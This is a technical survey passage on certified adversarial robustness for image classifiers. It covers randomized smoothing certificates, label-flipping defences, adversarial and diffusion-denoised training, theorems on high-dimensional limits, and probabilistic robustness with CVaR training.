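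In an ℓ₀ ball, an attacker can set a few entries to anything, so adding random numbers to each entry doesn't help. The noise has to hide entries instead. Suppose it blanks out each pixel independently with probability 0.9. If an attacker has changed three pixels, all three are blank with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, and in those cases the attacked image looks exactly like the clean one. The vote for A can therefore fall by at most 0.271, and pA > 0.771 is enough for a certificate. The same reasoning covers up to six changed pixels but not seven, because 0.9⁷ is below one half.

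This simple bound can be improved. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) derives tight bounds for discrete noise against ℓ₀ attacks, and shows that knowing the type of base classifier, such as a decision tree, allows even larger radii. For sequences, *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes elements at random. It bounds the vote at an altered sequence using the vote at the original and the longest subsequence the two sequences share, so it can cover insertions and deletions, which no ℓp ball describes.

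Hong and colleagues also allow a different amount of noise for each pixel. If pixel i gets noise scaled by sᵢ, their proof divides each pixel by its own scale, which makes the noise equal across pixels so that the usual certificate applies. The certified set is therefore every δ with ‖(δ₁/s₁, …, δ_d/s_d)‖ ≤ R, which for the ℓ₂ norm is an ellipsoid. With two pixels, scales of 1 and 3, and R = 2.33, the ellipsoid extends 2.33 along the first pixel's axis and 6.98 along the second's. The largest ball inside it has radius 2.33, the product of R and the smallest scale.

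Uneven noise thus helps against an ordinary ℓ₂ adversary only if f classifies better under it, which raises pA. The proof also assumes that the noise scales are the same at x and x + δ. If another network chooses the scales for each image, an attacker might influence them. Hong and colleagues treat that case separately.

Randomized smoothing also works on inputs other than images. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, treats the training process as the base function, with the training labels among its inputs. The method flips each label with some probability, trains a classifier on the result, and repeats. The majority vote of these classifiers on a test image is then certifiably the same for every training set with at most a certain number of altered labels. The underlying paper, *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping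 Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), describes all smoothing guarantees in general terms as a distance between noise distributions and a rule for how much distance a given vote can tolerate.

Training thousands of networks for each certificate would be impractical, so Rosenfeld keeps a pre-trained network fixed as a source of features and retrains only a least-squares classifier on top. For a given test image, the classifier's output is a weighted sum of the training labels, with weights that need computing only once. Because the random labels are independent, a Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that such a sum strays far from its mean, gives a lower bound on the vote without any sampling. The certificate is therefore deterministic and has no α.

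An ordinary network trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s did worse than guessing after an attacker flipped 4% of the training labels, while the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 75%. A certified prediction can still be wrong, but it would have been wrong with the original labels too.

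## Training smoothed classifiers and the accuracy they certify

The smoothing certificate holds for any base classifier f, but its radius depends on how consistently f labels noisy copies of an image. Ordinary classifiers do this badly, because a training set of clean photographs contains nothing like the noisy pictures that f has to vote on. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained f on noisy images, with the same standard deviation σ that they later used for the vote. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, at each of three noise levels. They then certified 500 ImageNet test images with 100,000 draws per image and α = 0.001:

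| σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | At 1 | At 1.5 | At 2 | At 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros come from the 3.81σ cap, and the other figures show what raising the cap with more noise costs in accuracy. Summaries of this experiment usually give the best figure at each radius, which is 49% at 0.5, 37% at 1 and 12% at 3, but no single classifier achieves all of these. The one that certifies 12% at radius 3 certifies only 38% at radius 0.5. (The paper's own summary lists σ = 0.5 for the 19% at radius 2. That must be a slip, since the cap at that noise level is 1.91.)

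Cohen and colleagues also compared smoothing on CIFAR-10 with the strongest deterministic ℓ₂ method of the time. Smoothing certified more images at all but the smallest radii when both methods used the same small network, and at every radius when smoothing used a 110-layer network.

### Adversarial training for the vote

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, improved f with adversarial training. Their method, SmoothAdv, needs adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier, and a majority vote has no useful gradient. They therefore attack a soft version of it. Let F(x)ᵧ be the probability that the network gives to the correct label y. The attack searches an ℓ₂ ball around x for the image x′ that maximises

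−log E over η [ F(x′ + η)ᵧ ],

the loss of the averaged prediction. Cohen and colleagues had tried the average of the losses instead, E over η [ −log F(x′ + η)ᵧ ], and found the attack ineffective.

An example with two classes and two noisy copies of each image shows the difference. Suppose that at one candidate image the network gives the correct class a probability of 90% on the first copy and 0.1% on the second. At another candidate, it gives the correct class 40% on both copies. The average loss is higher at the first candidate (3.51 against 0.92), although the network still classifies one of its copies correctly. The loss of the average probability is higher at the second (0.92 against 0.80), where the network misclassifies both copies.

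Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw m noise vectors for each image.
2. Take a few gradient steps from the clean image, within the ball, to raise the loss of the prediction averaged over those m vectors.
3. Add the same m vectors to the attacked image and train f on the results, with the correct label.

On ImageNet, Salman and colleagues used one noisy copy of each image (m = 1) to save time, which makes the two losses identical. The gains there must therefore come from something other than the difference between the losses, probably from running the attack on the noisy image. In a comparison that also used one copy, SmoothAdv certified more images than ordinary PGD training of f, even when the PGD version added noise to the images after the attack.

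With the same architecture, number of draws and number of test images as Cohen and colleagues, SmoothAdv raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 (σ = 0.25), from 37% to 43% at radius 1 (σ = 0.5) and from 19% to 27% at radius 2 (σ = 1). Clean accuracy fell by two or three points for the models used at the two smaller radii. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, with the best noise level for each radius, certified accuracy rose from 43% to 58% at radius 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at radius 1. Adding unlabelled training images raised these to 63% and 40%. Salman and colleagues chose the best of many training settings at each radius from the test results, so the figures are slightly inflated.

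The certificate comes entirely from the vote and the theorem, and the training attack affects only how accurately f classifies the noisy inputs. If the attack misses the worst perturbations, the certified radii may be smaller than they could have been, but they are still valid. Using an attack this way is much safer than treating its failure as evidence of robustness.

The ℓ₂ certificates also cover small ℓ∞ balls. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ₂ ball of radius 0.435 contains the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255, and Salman and colleagues' best network certified 68.2% of images at that radius with 86.2% clean accuracy. CC-Dist, the recent deterministic method, certified 64.4% with 81.6% clean accuracy, though without extra training data. CC-Dist does better at 8/255, where it certified 35.1% of images. Covering that ball takes an ℓ₂ radius of 1.74, and SmoothAdv certified at most 25% at 1.75.

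### Denoising with a diffusion model

Training a network on noise from scratch gives up the accuracy of the best existing classifiers. Denoised smoothing, which Hadi Salman and colleagues introduced in 2020, puts a denoiser in front of an existing classifier and treats the pair as f, so the same certificate applies. But the denoisers they built for this purpose were too weak, and the method certified only 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5.

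Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. They learn to do this by reconstructing training images x from mixtures √a·x + √(1 − a)·noise, where a ranges from 1 (no noise) to nearly 0. Dividing the mixture by √a gives x plus noise of variance (1 − a)/a. To denoise a copy with noise level σ, one therefore solves (1 − a)/a = σ² for a, multiplies the noisy image by √a and runs the model. Diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, twice the usual range, so σ = 0.5 becomes 1 and a is 0.5. The certified radius must then be halved to return to the usual scale.

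Carlini and colleagues run the diffusion model only once per noisy copy. The usual chain of many small steps produces sharper images, but each step adds fresh noise, and the model fills in details that were not in the original. Classifiers correctly labelled the blurry one-step reconstructions more often than the sharper ones.

Carlini and colleagues trained seven denoisers on CIFAR-10 to find out why a diffusion model that runs only once should beat a purpose-built denoiser. With a denoiser trained only at σ = 0.5, an existing classifier recognised 60.1% of images at that noise level. This rose to 68.1% when the denoiser was trained on three noise levels at once, and to 72.3% when it was trained on the full range that diffusion models normally use.

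The ImageNet experiments combined an unmodified 552-million-parameter diffusion model with an unmodified BEiT, a 305-million-parameter classifier with 88.6% accuracy on clean images. They certified 1,000 test images with 10,000 draws each. Certified accuracy was 71.1% at radius 0.5 (σ = 0.25), 54.3% at radius 1 (σ = 0.5) and 29.5% at radius 2 (σ = 1). The best earlier result at radius 0.5 was 57%. The method did about as well as earlier ones at radius 2 and much worse at radius 3, with 13.1% against 23.4%.

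The classifier is the same throughout, so the drop in its clean accuracy directly measures the effect of smoothing. Accuracy fell from 88.6% without smoothing to 82.8%, 77.1% and 60.0% at the three noise levels.

BEiT benefited from large amounts of pretraining data. On CIFAR-10, with 100,000 draws and all 10,000 test images, a pretrained classifier had a certified accuracy of 63.0% at radius 0.5, compared with 55.7% for one trained only on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning the second classifier on denoised images raised its certified accuracy to 63.8%, so pretraining seems to have helped mostly by making the classifier more tolerant of the denoiser's mistakes.

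### Errors left by the denoiser

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write these mistakes out explicitly. If u is the true noise in units of σ and û is the model's estimate of it, the denoised image is

x + σ(u − û).

The classifier receives the original image plus σ times the estimation error, so its input differs from the images it was trained on, a mismatch called covariate shift. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the original and its reconstruction grew steadily with σ, which may be why Carlini and colleagues' method loses its advantage at large radii.

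A classifier fine-tuned on random noise trains mostly on typical errors. To find worse ones, Hedayatnia and colleagues draw a noise vector, take one gradient step on the noise to increase the classifier's loss on the denoised image, and fine-tune the classifier on the result. This is adversarial training, except that the adversary controls the smoothing noise instead of the image.

They certified 100 ImageNet images with 10,000 draws each, using a smaller version of BEiT. Without fine-tuning, certified accuracy was 62%, 54% and 30% at radii 0.5, 1 and 2. Random fine-tuning gave 68%, 59% and 39%, and adversarial fine-tuning gave 74%, 64% and 40%. With 100 images, the gain from adversarial over random fine-tuning is five images at radius 1 and one at radius 2. The results on 500 CIFAR-10 images also improved, from 42.8% to 46.6% at radius 1.

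Better denoising is another option. Carlini and colleagues tried a sampler that takes many steps without adding noise, and at σ = 1 it raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%. But the sampler runs the diffusion model 35 times per noisy copy. Steps that add noise are less promising. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) found that the extra variance systematically lowered clean accuracy in ImageNet experiments with the same diffusion model.

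### A noise level for each image

All these systems use one σ for every image, although the σ that gives the largest radius varies widely between images. Choosing σ separately for each image might let an attacker change the choice. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) prove in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* that the usual certificate still holds if the chosen σ is constant throughout the certified ball. The proof uses the Lipschitz property of the smoothed vote.

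To guarantee that σ is constant, Sun and colleagues also smooth the choice of σ. A second network chooses among the available noise levels, treating them as classes, and randomized smoothing certifies a radius within which its choice cannot change. The final radius is the smaller of this radius and the one certified for the original classifier. Splitting α equally between the two certificates barely shortens the radius. To train the second network, Sun and colleagues label each training image with the noise level that gives it the largest radius, estimated from only 100 draws.

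On ImageNet, with 10,000 draws and a choice between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, the system certified 60.6%, 48.0% and 17.0% at radii 0.5, 1 and 2, with 74.0% clean accuracy. Sun and colleagues report a 17.1% relative improvement at radius 1 over Multiscale, the previous best method of this type, which certified 41.0%. Multiscale did better at radius 2, with 25.2%.

Their own test of Carlini and colleagues' method with a fixed σ = 0.5 gave certified accuracy of 64.4% at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1, with slightly higher clean accuracy than the adaptive system. A fixed σ = 1 gave 24.0% at radius 2. The adaptive system's advantage is that one classifier covers the whole range, whereas the σ = 0.5 classifier certifies nothing at radius 2. A defender who knows which radius matters would do better with a fixed σ.

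### The best figures and the deterministic alternative

The table puts the ImageNet results together, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Source | σ at the three radii | Draws | Test images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 100,000 | 500 | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 19% (44%) |
| Salman and colleagues | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 100,000 | 500 | 56% (65%) | 43% (54%) | 27% (40%) |
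| Carlini and colleagues | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| Sun and colleagues | Chosen per image | 10,000 | Not stated | 60.6% (74.0%) | 48.0% (74.0%) | 17.0% (74.0%) |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 74% (79%) | 64% (79%) | 40% (68%) |

Hedayatnia and colleagues report the highest figure at every radius, but they tested only 100 images, so the 95% sampling error is nine or ten points either way. Their 74% at radius 0.5 is therefore statistically indistinguishable from the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues measured on 1,000 images. The lead at radius 1 is more convincing, particularly since the smaller classifier started from about the same 54%. Adversarial fine-tuning of the larger classifier might do better still, but nobody in this group has tried it.

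Deterministic methods are far behind randomized smoothing on ImageNet. The largest LipNeXt network, with two billion parameters, certifies 22.4% of images at radius 1 with 41.0% clean accuracy. Using smoothing, Cohen and colleagues certified 37% at that radius in 2019 with an ordinary ResNet-50, and Carlini and colleagues certified more than twice as many images as LipNeXt does. Smoothing's failure probability cannot explain the gap, since at α = 0.001 false certificates add at most a tenth of a percentage point on average. LipNeXt does have the advantage of needing only one forward pass, whereas smoothing needs thousands.

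### Passes, time and the number of draws

Cohen and colleagues' certificate takes 100,100 passes through a ResNet-50 for each image, including 100 to choose the candidate class. Certifying an image took 110 seconds, at about 900 passes per second. The smaller CIFAR-10 images took 15 seconds each.

Diffusion denoising needs far more computation per pass. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues processed 825 noisy copies per second on an A100, a data-centre graphics card. At that speed, 100,000 draws for one image take two minutes, and the full test set takes about 340 hours for each noise level. For ImageNet, they give a latency of "1.5 seconds per image" at a batch size of 32. This is very likely the time for a whole batch, in which case 10,000 draws take about eight minutes. They would take over four hours if it were the time for each noisy copy, but Sun and colleagues' training costs with the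 same two models imply a speed of a dozen or so copies per second.

Choosing the noise level requires further computation. On CIFAR-10, with 10,000 draws, Sun and colleagues' method took 22.6 seconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing. Training added more computation than this, since labelling the ImageNet training images with their best noise levels took about 5,400 GPU-hours.

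Prediction without a certificate takes less computation, but it still requires a vote over noisy draws. With 100 draws, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per image and had 65% accuracy at σ = 0.25. At the more likely speed for Carlini and colleagues' system, 100 draws would take about five seconds, which is slow for most applications.

Using fewer draws for the certificate reduces the certified radius only slightly at first. If 99% of the votes go to one class, the radius is 2.29σ with 100,000 draws, 2.21σ with 10,000, 1.98σ with 1,000 and 1.35σ with 100. The number of draws matters much more near the cap. To certify radius 3 at σ = 1, the true vote share must exceed 99.865%. An image can still pass if about 100 of 100,000 votes go to other classes, but with 10,000 draws at most three can.

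The diffusion results at radius 3 use 10,000 draws, while those of Cohen and colleagues and Salman and colleagues use 100,000, so part of the diffusion models' apparent weakness there may come from the smaller sample. The effect is slight at radius 2, where certification allows about 1.8% of the votes to go to other classes with 10,000 draws and 2.1% with 100,000.

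## Theorems on the limits of smoothing in high dimensions

The smoothing certificate σΦ⁻¹(pA) does not depend on the number of pixels, so a large image can have the same ℓ₂ radius as a small one. But the same radius allows less change per pixel in a larger image. If an adversary changes all d entries of an image by ε, the ℓ₂ length of the change is ε√d. The largest ℓ∞ ball inside an ℓ₂ ball of radius R therefore has radius R/√d.

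The factor √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) and 388 for ImageNet (150,528 values). The table gives the ℓ₂ radius that covers each ℓ∞ change, and the noise that certifies it when pA = 0.999:

| Change per pixel | CIFAR-10: ℓ₂ radius | CIFAR-10: σ | ImageNet: ℓ₂ radius | ImageNet: σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 1.52 | 0.49 |
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 3.04 | 0.98 |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 0.28 | 6.09 | 1.97 |
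| 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.56 | 12.2 | 3.9 |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise with σ = 3.9 is typically several times larger than the difference between black and white. The ImageNet experiments described earlier stopped at σ = 1, where 100,000 draws cannot certify a radius above 3.81. None of those classifiers can certify any image at 4/255, the radius at which the RobustBench leader has 62.12% accuracy under AutoAttack. An ℓ₂ radius of 1 does not cover a change of one brightness level in every pixel.

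The perturbations certifiable from the vote shares under Gaussian noise form exactly an ℓ₂ ball, so a better analysis of that noise would not certify any others. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions would give similar guarantees for other norms. In 2020, three groups proved that, under their assumptions, no noise distribution avoids the factor √d for ℓ∞.

### How much noise any distribution must add

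Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, allowed any noise distribution, including ones where the noise in different pixels is related, as long as every image gets the same one. They required the guarantee to hold for every base classifier: if the leading class is ahead by more than Δ in vote share, no ℓ∞ change of up to ε may alter the winner. The noise variance, averaged over the pixels, must then be at least

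ε²d(1 − Δ) / (800Δ²).

The standard deviation therefore has to grow in proportion to √d. For other ℓp norms with p ≥ 2, the factor d in the variance becomes d^(1−2/p), which is constant for ℓ₂. Concentrating the noise in a few pixels does not help, because at least 99% of the pixels need variance that grows at this rate.

The proof has three steps:

1. The noise must look almost the same after a shift by any permitted perturbation v. If some region's probability fell by more than Δ after the shift, a base classifier built on that region could have a lead above Δ at x and lose it at x + v.
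2. In one dimension, cut the line into intervals of length ε. The probabilities of two intervals can differ by at most Δ, and distant intervals have almost no probability, so no interval can hold much more than Δ. The noise must therefore spread over about 1/Δ intervals, which makes its typical size at least of order ε/Δ.
3. In d dimensions, the ℓ∞ ball has corners at distance ε√d, and many of them lie in perpendicular directions. In four dimensions, for example, (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) are all perpendicular. There are always at least d/2 perpendicular directions with corners nearly this far away. The noise must spread over a distance of order ε√d in each of them, and by Pythagoras' theorem its total squared length is of order ε²d².

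The theorem establishes how fast the required noise grows with dimension, but the constant 800 makes the bound too weak to rule out much at ImageNet's size. At a radius of 8/255 and a lead of 0.998 (pA = 0.999 with two classes), the bound requires noise of only about 0.02, while Gaussian smoothing needs 3.9.

Gaussian noise achieves this rate, so Blum and colleagues conclude that certifying in ℓ₂ and dividing by √d is almost optimal. Uniform noise is far worse. If each pixel gets noise between −r and r, brightening every pixel by ε shifts the box of possible noisy images so that only a fraction (1 − ε/2r)^d of it overlaps the original box. With pA = 0.999, a certificate at 8/255 on ImageNet would need r to be about 3,400 times the range from black to white.

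On small images the conversion still gives useful certificates. Without extra data, Blum and colleagues trained a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier that certified 62.6% of images at 2/255 and had 78.8% clean accuracy. They considered this too low for security-critical uses.

### Independent noise and average brightness

*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) studies a narrower class, in which each pixel's noise is drawn independently from the same continuous, symmetric distribution, such as a Gaussian, Laplace or uniform distribution. It proves that for p > 2 the largest certifiable ℓp radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2−1/p), which is 1/√d for ℓ∞. Separate theorems cover noise drawn uniformly from an ℓ₁ or ℓ∞ ball.

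A base classifier that uses only the average brightness of an image shows why. Averaging d independent noise values reduces their standard deviation from σ to σ/√d, so the classifier can easily detect a slight brightening of the whole image. With σ = 1 on ImageNet, the average has a standard deviation of 0.0026, and a brightening of 8/255 is twelve times as large.

Suppose there are two classes, and this classifier returns A unless the noisy image's average brightness exceeds that of x by more than t. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, a vote share of pA requires a threshold t no larger than

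σ / √(2d(1 − pA)).

A loses its majority when every pixel is brightened by more than t. This base classifier is consistent with the vote shares at x, so no method that relies only on those shares can certify an ℓ∞ radius larger than t. With pA = 0.999, the limit is 22.4σ/√d, while Gaussian noise achieves 3.09σ/√d. Any noise of this type therefore needs a standard deviation of at least 0.54 to certify a radius of 8/255 on ImageNet.

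### What vote shares alone can certify

A need for heavy noise does not by itself prove that the resulting classifier is useless. Yang and colleagues therefore included usefulness in their theorem. They also let the noise distribution vary in any way from image to image, which neither of the other two results allows. Their definition has two conditions:

- Robustness: whenever a base classifier gives a class a vote share of at least 1/2 + s at x, that class keeps at least half the vote at every image within distance ε.
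- Accuracy: for any two images at distance 1 or more, some base classifier has vote shares that differ by at least a between them.

If s/a is below a fixed constant, ε is at most a constant times min(1, d^(1/p−1/2)). The limit for ℓ∞ is proportional to 1/√d, and the limits for ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ do not grow with the size of the image. Gaussian noise achieves the best possible dependence on d in all these norms.

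The proof treats smoothing as a map from images to noise distributions. This map must roughly preserve distances, because robustness requires nearby images to have similar distributions and accuracy requires distant images to have different ones. Distances between probability distributions behave like ℓ₁ distances. In such a space, the sum of any d unit vectors with random signs has average length at least of order √d. But if each vector changes a different pixel by 1, the sum always has ℓ∞ length 1. A map from ℓ∞ into such a space must therefore distort some distances by a factor of order √d.

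In ℓ∞, the accuracy condition is stronger than Yang and colleagues suggest. They call it very mild because any base classifier may be used to tell the two images apart. But two images are at distance 1 if a single pixel is black in one and white in the other, and with σ = 3.9, no base classifier's vote share could differ by more than about 10 percentage points between them. A useful classifier has no reason to distinguish such images. It needs to distinguish photographs of different objects, which usually differ in thousands of pixels.

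The theorem assumes two classes, but it also applies to the usual multiclass certificates, which bound the leading class and the runner-up separately. Its other main assumption is that the certificate uses only the vote probability. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* says this is why smoothing works on any classifier without modification.

### An ℓ₂ bound that contains 1/√d

A later theorem seems to contradict the claim that Gaussian ℓ₂ radii do not depend on d. Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, considered all continuous noise distributions that are symmetric about the origin. Apart from a correction of less than one part in a million to the vote share, their bound is

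certified ℓ₂ radius < (5/√d) × Ψ⁻¹(pA),

where Ψ⁻¹(pA) is the radius of the ball around the origin that contains a share pA of the noise. Wu and colleagues summarise this as a radius that scales as 1/√d.

However, Ψ⁻¹(pA) also depends on d. The squared length of Gaussian noise is the sum of d squared components, each averaging σ², so its length is typically close to σ√d. With pA = 0.999, Ψ⁻¹(pA) is about 57.6σ on CIFAR-10 and 390σ on ImageNet, and the bounds are 5.2σ and 5.0σ, respectively. Both bounds are consistent with the actual Gaussian radius of 3.09σ.

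The radius shrinks as 1/√d only if the total length of the noise stays fixed, so that each pixel gets less noise as the image grows. Wu and colleagues plot this case by setting σ = 1/√d. For a fixed σ, changing the noise distribution may make little difference in ℓ₂. In *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) derived the radius for a family of non-Gaussian distributions and found that it converges to the Gaussian formula as d grows.

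### Double sampling

Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023), in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability*, found plenty of theory about the dimension problem but few attempts to solve it. One attempt they discuss, *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), supplements the single vote probability by measuring how often the base classifier is correct under a second noise distribution. The certificate has to allow only for base classifiers that match both measurements.

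In principle, one extra measurement can give the smoothed classifier's true radius. This would happen if the second distribution covered exactly the region where a two-class base classifier returns A, because the measurement would then identify that region. Nobody knows this region for a neural network, so on ImageNet Li and colleagues mostly use a cruder second distribution, the original noise restricted to vectors shorter than some length T.

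They assume that the base classifier makes essentially no errors on these shorter vectors. This excludes the half-space classifier that is the worst case for the usual certificate, because it makes errors on both short and long vectors. For large enough d, the certified ℓ₂ radius is at least 0.02σ√d, which corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.02σ at any image size. On ImageNet, the ℓ₂ bound would be 7.8σ, and σ = 1.6 would be enough to certify an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

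The theorem also requires a special noise distribution. In high dimensions, Gaussian noise vectors all have nearly the same length, and on ImageNet their lengths typically vary by only about 0.2%. Li and colleagues use a "generalized Gaussian" whose vectors have the same average squared length, but whose lengths vary much more. They prove that a radius proportional to √d is impossible if the noise is too close to an ordinary Gaussian.

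No finite sample can show that a classifier never errs on the shorter vectors, and most of the growth with d disappears once Li and colleagues account for sampling error. In their main experiments, they drew 50,000 samples from each of the two distributions and compared their certificate with the standard one for the same networks and the same generalized Gaussian noise. For networks trained on noisy images, certified accuracy at ℓ₂ radius 2 rose from 13.7% with the standard certificate to 18.7% with theirs on ImageNet, and from 4.1% to 6.4% on CIFAR-10.

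The ImageNet result is no better than the 19% that Cohen and colleagues got with Gaussian noise and the ordinary certificate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Gaussian smoothing with strong training matches or slightly outperforms their method. They suggest that training designed for double sampling could change this.

Other researchers have measured the gradient of the vote share, but Li and colleagues found that this helps little and takes many samples. Yang and colleagues mention an algorithm that computes many statistics of the base classifier, but it is about 100 times slower than computing certificates from the vote alone.

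### Splitting the image

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, restrict the base classifier instead. They divide the pixels into two interleaved half-resolution images, smooth a separate classifier on each, and add the two classifiers' vote shares. Neither classifier receives the other's pixels, so the certificate need not cover every possible function of the whole image. Their method is unrelated to the one with almost the same name that chooses a noise level for each image.

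If the leading class has vote shares p₁ and p₂ in the two halves, the certified radius is

(σ/√2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

The adversary can change the result only if the lengths of its perturbations to the two halves add up to at least σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)). The two perturbations affect different pixels, so the smallest overall perturbation splits this sum equally and has length equal to the sum divided by √2.

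With equal vote shares, the certified radius is √2 times the ordinary one. But each classifier has only half the pixels, which usually lowers its vote share. If the top class would get 99% of the votes on the whole image, splitting increases the radius only if that class gets more than 95% on each half. Xia and colleagues report substantial improvements in accuracy and certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

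They present the method as a solution to the 1/√d decline, and give its upper bound as proportional to 1/√m + 1/√n for halves with m and n values. For equal halves this is still proportional to 1/√d, so only the constant improves. Ordinary smoothing could sometimes achieve the same gain with more noise. For example, if the two halves were identical, a single classifier could average them, which would reduce noise of √2σ to σ. It would then have the same vote share as each half-image classifier and a radius of √2σΦ⁻¹(pA), the same as splitting gives.

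### Larger images tolerate more noise

Averaging also weakens the case against smoothing large images. Cohen and colleagues argued that a high-resolution picture stays recognisable under heavier noise than a small one, so σ can increase with resolution. None of the theorems rules this out, because the argument drops their assumption that a useful classifier can tolerate only a fixed amount of noise per pixel. It also drops the requirement in Yang and colleagues' theorem that single-pixel differences remain detectable.

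Blum and colleagues' own experiment supports the argument. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 to 48 × 48 and 64 × 64 pixels and raised σ from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. The curves of certified accuracy against ℓ∞ radius were similar for all three sizes, which they took as confirmation that the ℓ∞ radius is proportional to σ/√d. But it also means that the classifier tolerated twice the noise when the image had four times as many pixels, so its ℓ∞ certificates did not get weaker.

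This is expected, because enlarging an image adds no information. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of the largest images reduces the noise from 0.24 to 0.12 and roughly recovers the original problem. The ℓ∞ radius stops shrinking, which is an improvement, but it does not grow.

By the same calculation, averaging 7 × 7 blocks of a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph with noise of σ = 3.9 gives a 32 × 32 thumbnail with noise of 0.56, the level that the table gives for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A good network could use the fine detail better than a plain average does, so classifying the full noisy photograph may be easier than classifying the thumbnail. The task is still likely to be very hard, since Salman and colleagues could certify only about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes instead of ten.

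## Guarantees that tolerate a small share of failures

Worst-case ℓ∞ certificates are harder to obtain for large images because an attacker can make thousands of tiny changes that all push the classifier's score the same way. Random changes mostly cancel out, so a guarantee that covers most perturbations instead of all of them avoids much of this difficulty. Another way to relax the guarantee is to keep the worst-case attacker but bound only the average failure rate over inputs.

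### Robustness to most perturbations

Robey and colleagues' definition of probabilistic robustness allows a model to fail on up to a share ρ of the perturbations drawn from a distribution μ. Their measure, ProbAcc(ρ), is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under at least a share 1 − ρ of those perturbations.

A linear classifier shows how much weaker this is than worst-case robustness. Suppose μ is uniform over an ℓ₂ ball of radius ε. Only the part of δ that points along the weight vector affects the score, and in d dimensions this part is close to normal with a standard deviation of ε/√d. The classifier therefore meets the condition if x lies at least

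εΦ⁻¹(1 − ρ)/√d

from the boundary. With ρ = 1%, this distance is 4.2% of ε on CIFAR-10 and 0.6% of ε on ImageNet. Worst-case robustness requires the full ε.

Robey and colleagues turn this calculation into a theorem about two classes whose images form Gaussian clouds. The gap between the best linear classifier's error under probabilistic robustness and the lowest possible error on clean data shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for any fixed ρ above zero, but does not shrink at ρ = 0. They also construct a family of classifiers for which worst-case learning needs more training examples than probabilistic learning. These results show that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness can disappear in simple models, but not whether it does in deep networks.

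### Training on the worst few draws

To train for a tolerance of ρ, one would like to minimise the loss that only a share ρ of perturbations exceed. This quantity is hard to optimise. Financial risk managers have the same problem with the losses of a portfolio, and they often use the average of the worst share ρ instead, called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. It is never smaller than the loss it replaces, and it has a convenient formula:

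CVaR = min over a of { a + E over δ [ max(ℓ(x + δ) − a, 0) ] / ρ }.

For example, suppose that of 20 random perturbations of an image, 18 give a loss of 0.1, one gives 2 and one gives 4. With ρ = 10%, the loss that only a tenth of the draws exceed is 0.1. The average of the worst tenth is 3, the maximum is 4, and the average over all 20 draws is 0.39. CVaR training mainly reduces the loss on the two worst draws, whereas training on random noise reduces the average over all 20 and PGD searches for a perturbation with a loss above 4.

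For each training image, Robey and colleagues draw 20 perturbations, adjust the threshold a by a few gradient steps, then update the network on the losses above a. Finding a is a convex problem, so it doesn't have the many local peaks of the problem PGD is used to solve.

On CIFAR-10, with uniform noise in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, Robey and colleagues' network classified 93.8% of clean images correctly and had a ProbAcc(0.01) of 88.6%. The same architecture had 84.4% and 82.3% after PGD training, and 94.4% and 79.2% after ordinary training. Robey and colleagues report a ProbAcc(0.01) lead of more than six points over all baselines, but the lead in their table is 5.65 points, because one adversarial method reached 82.9%.

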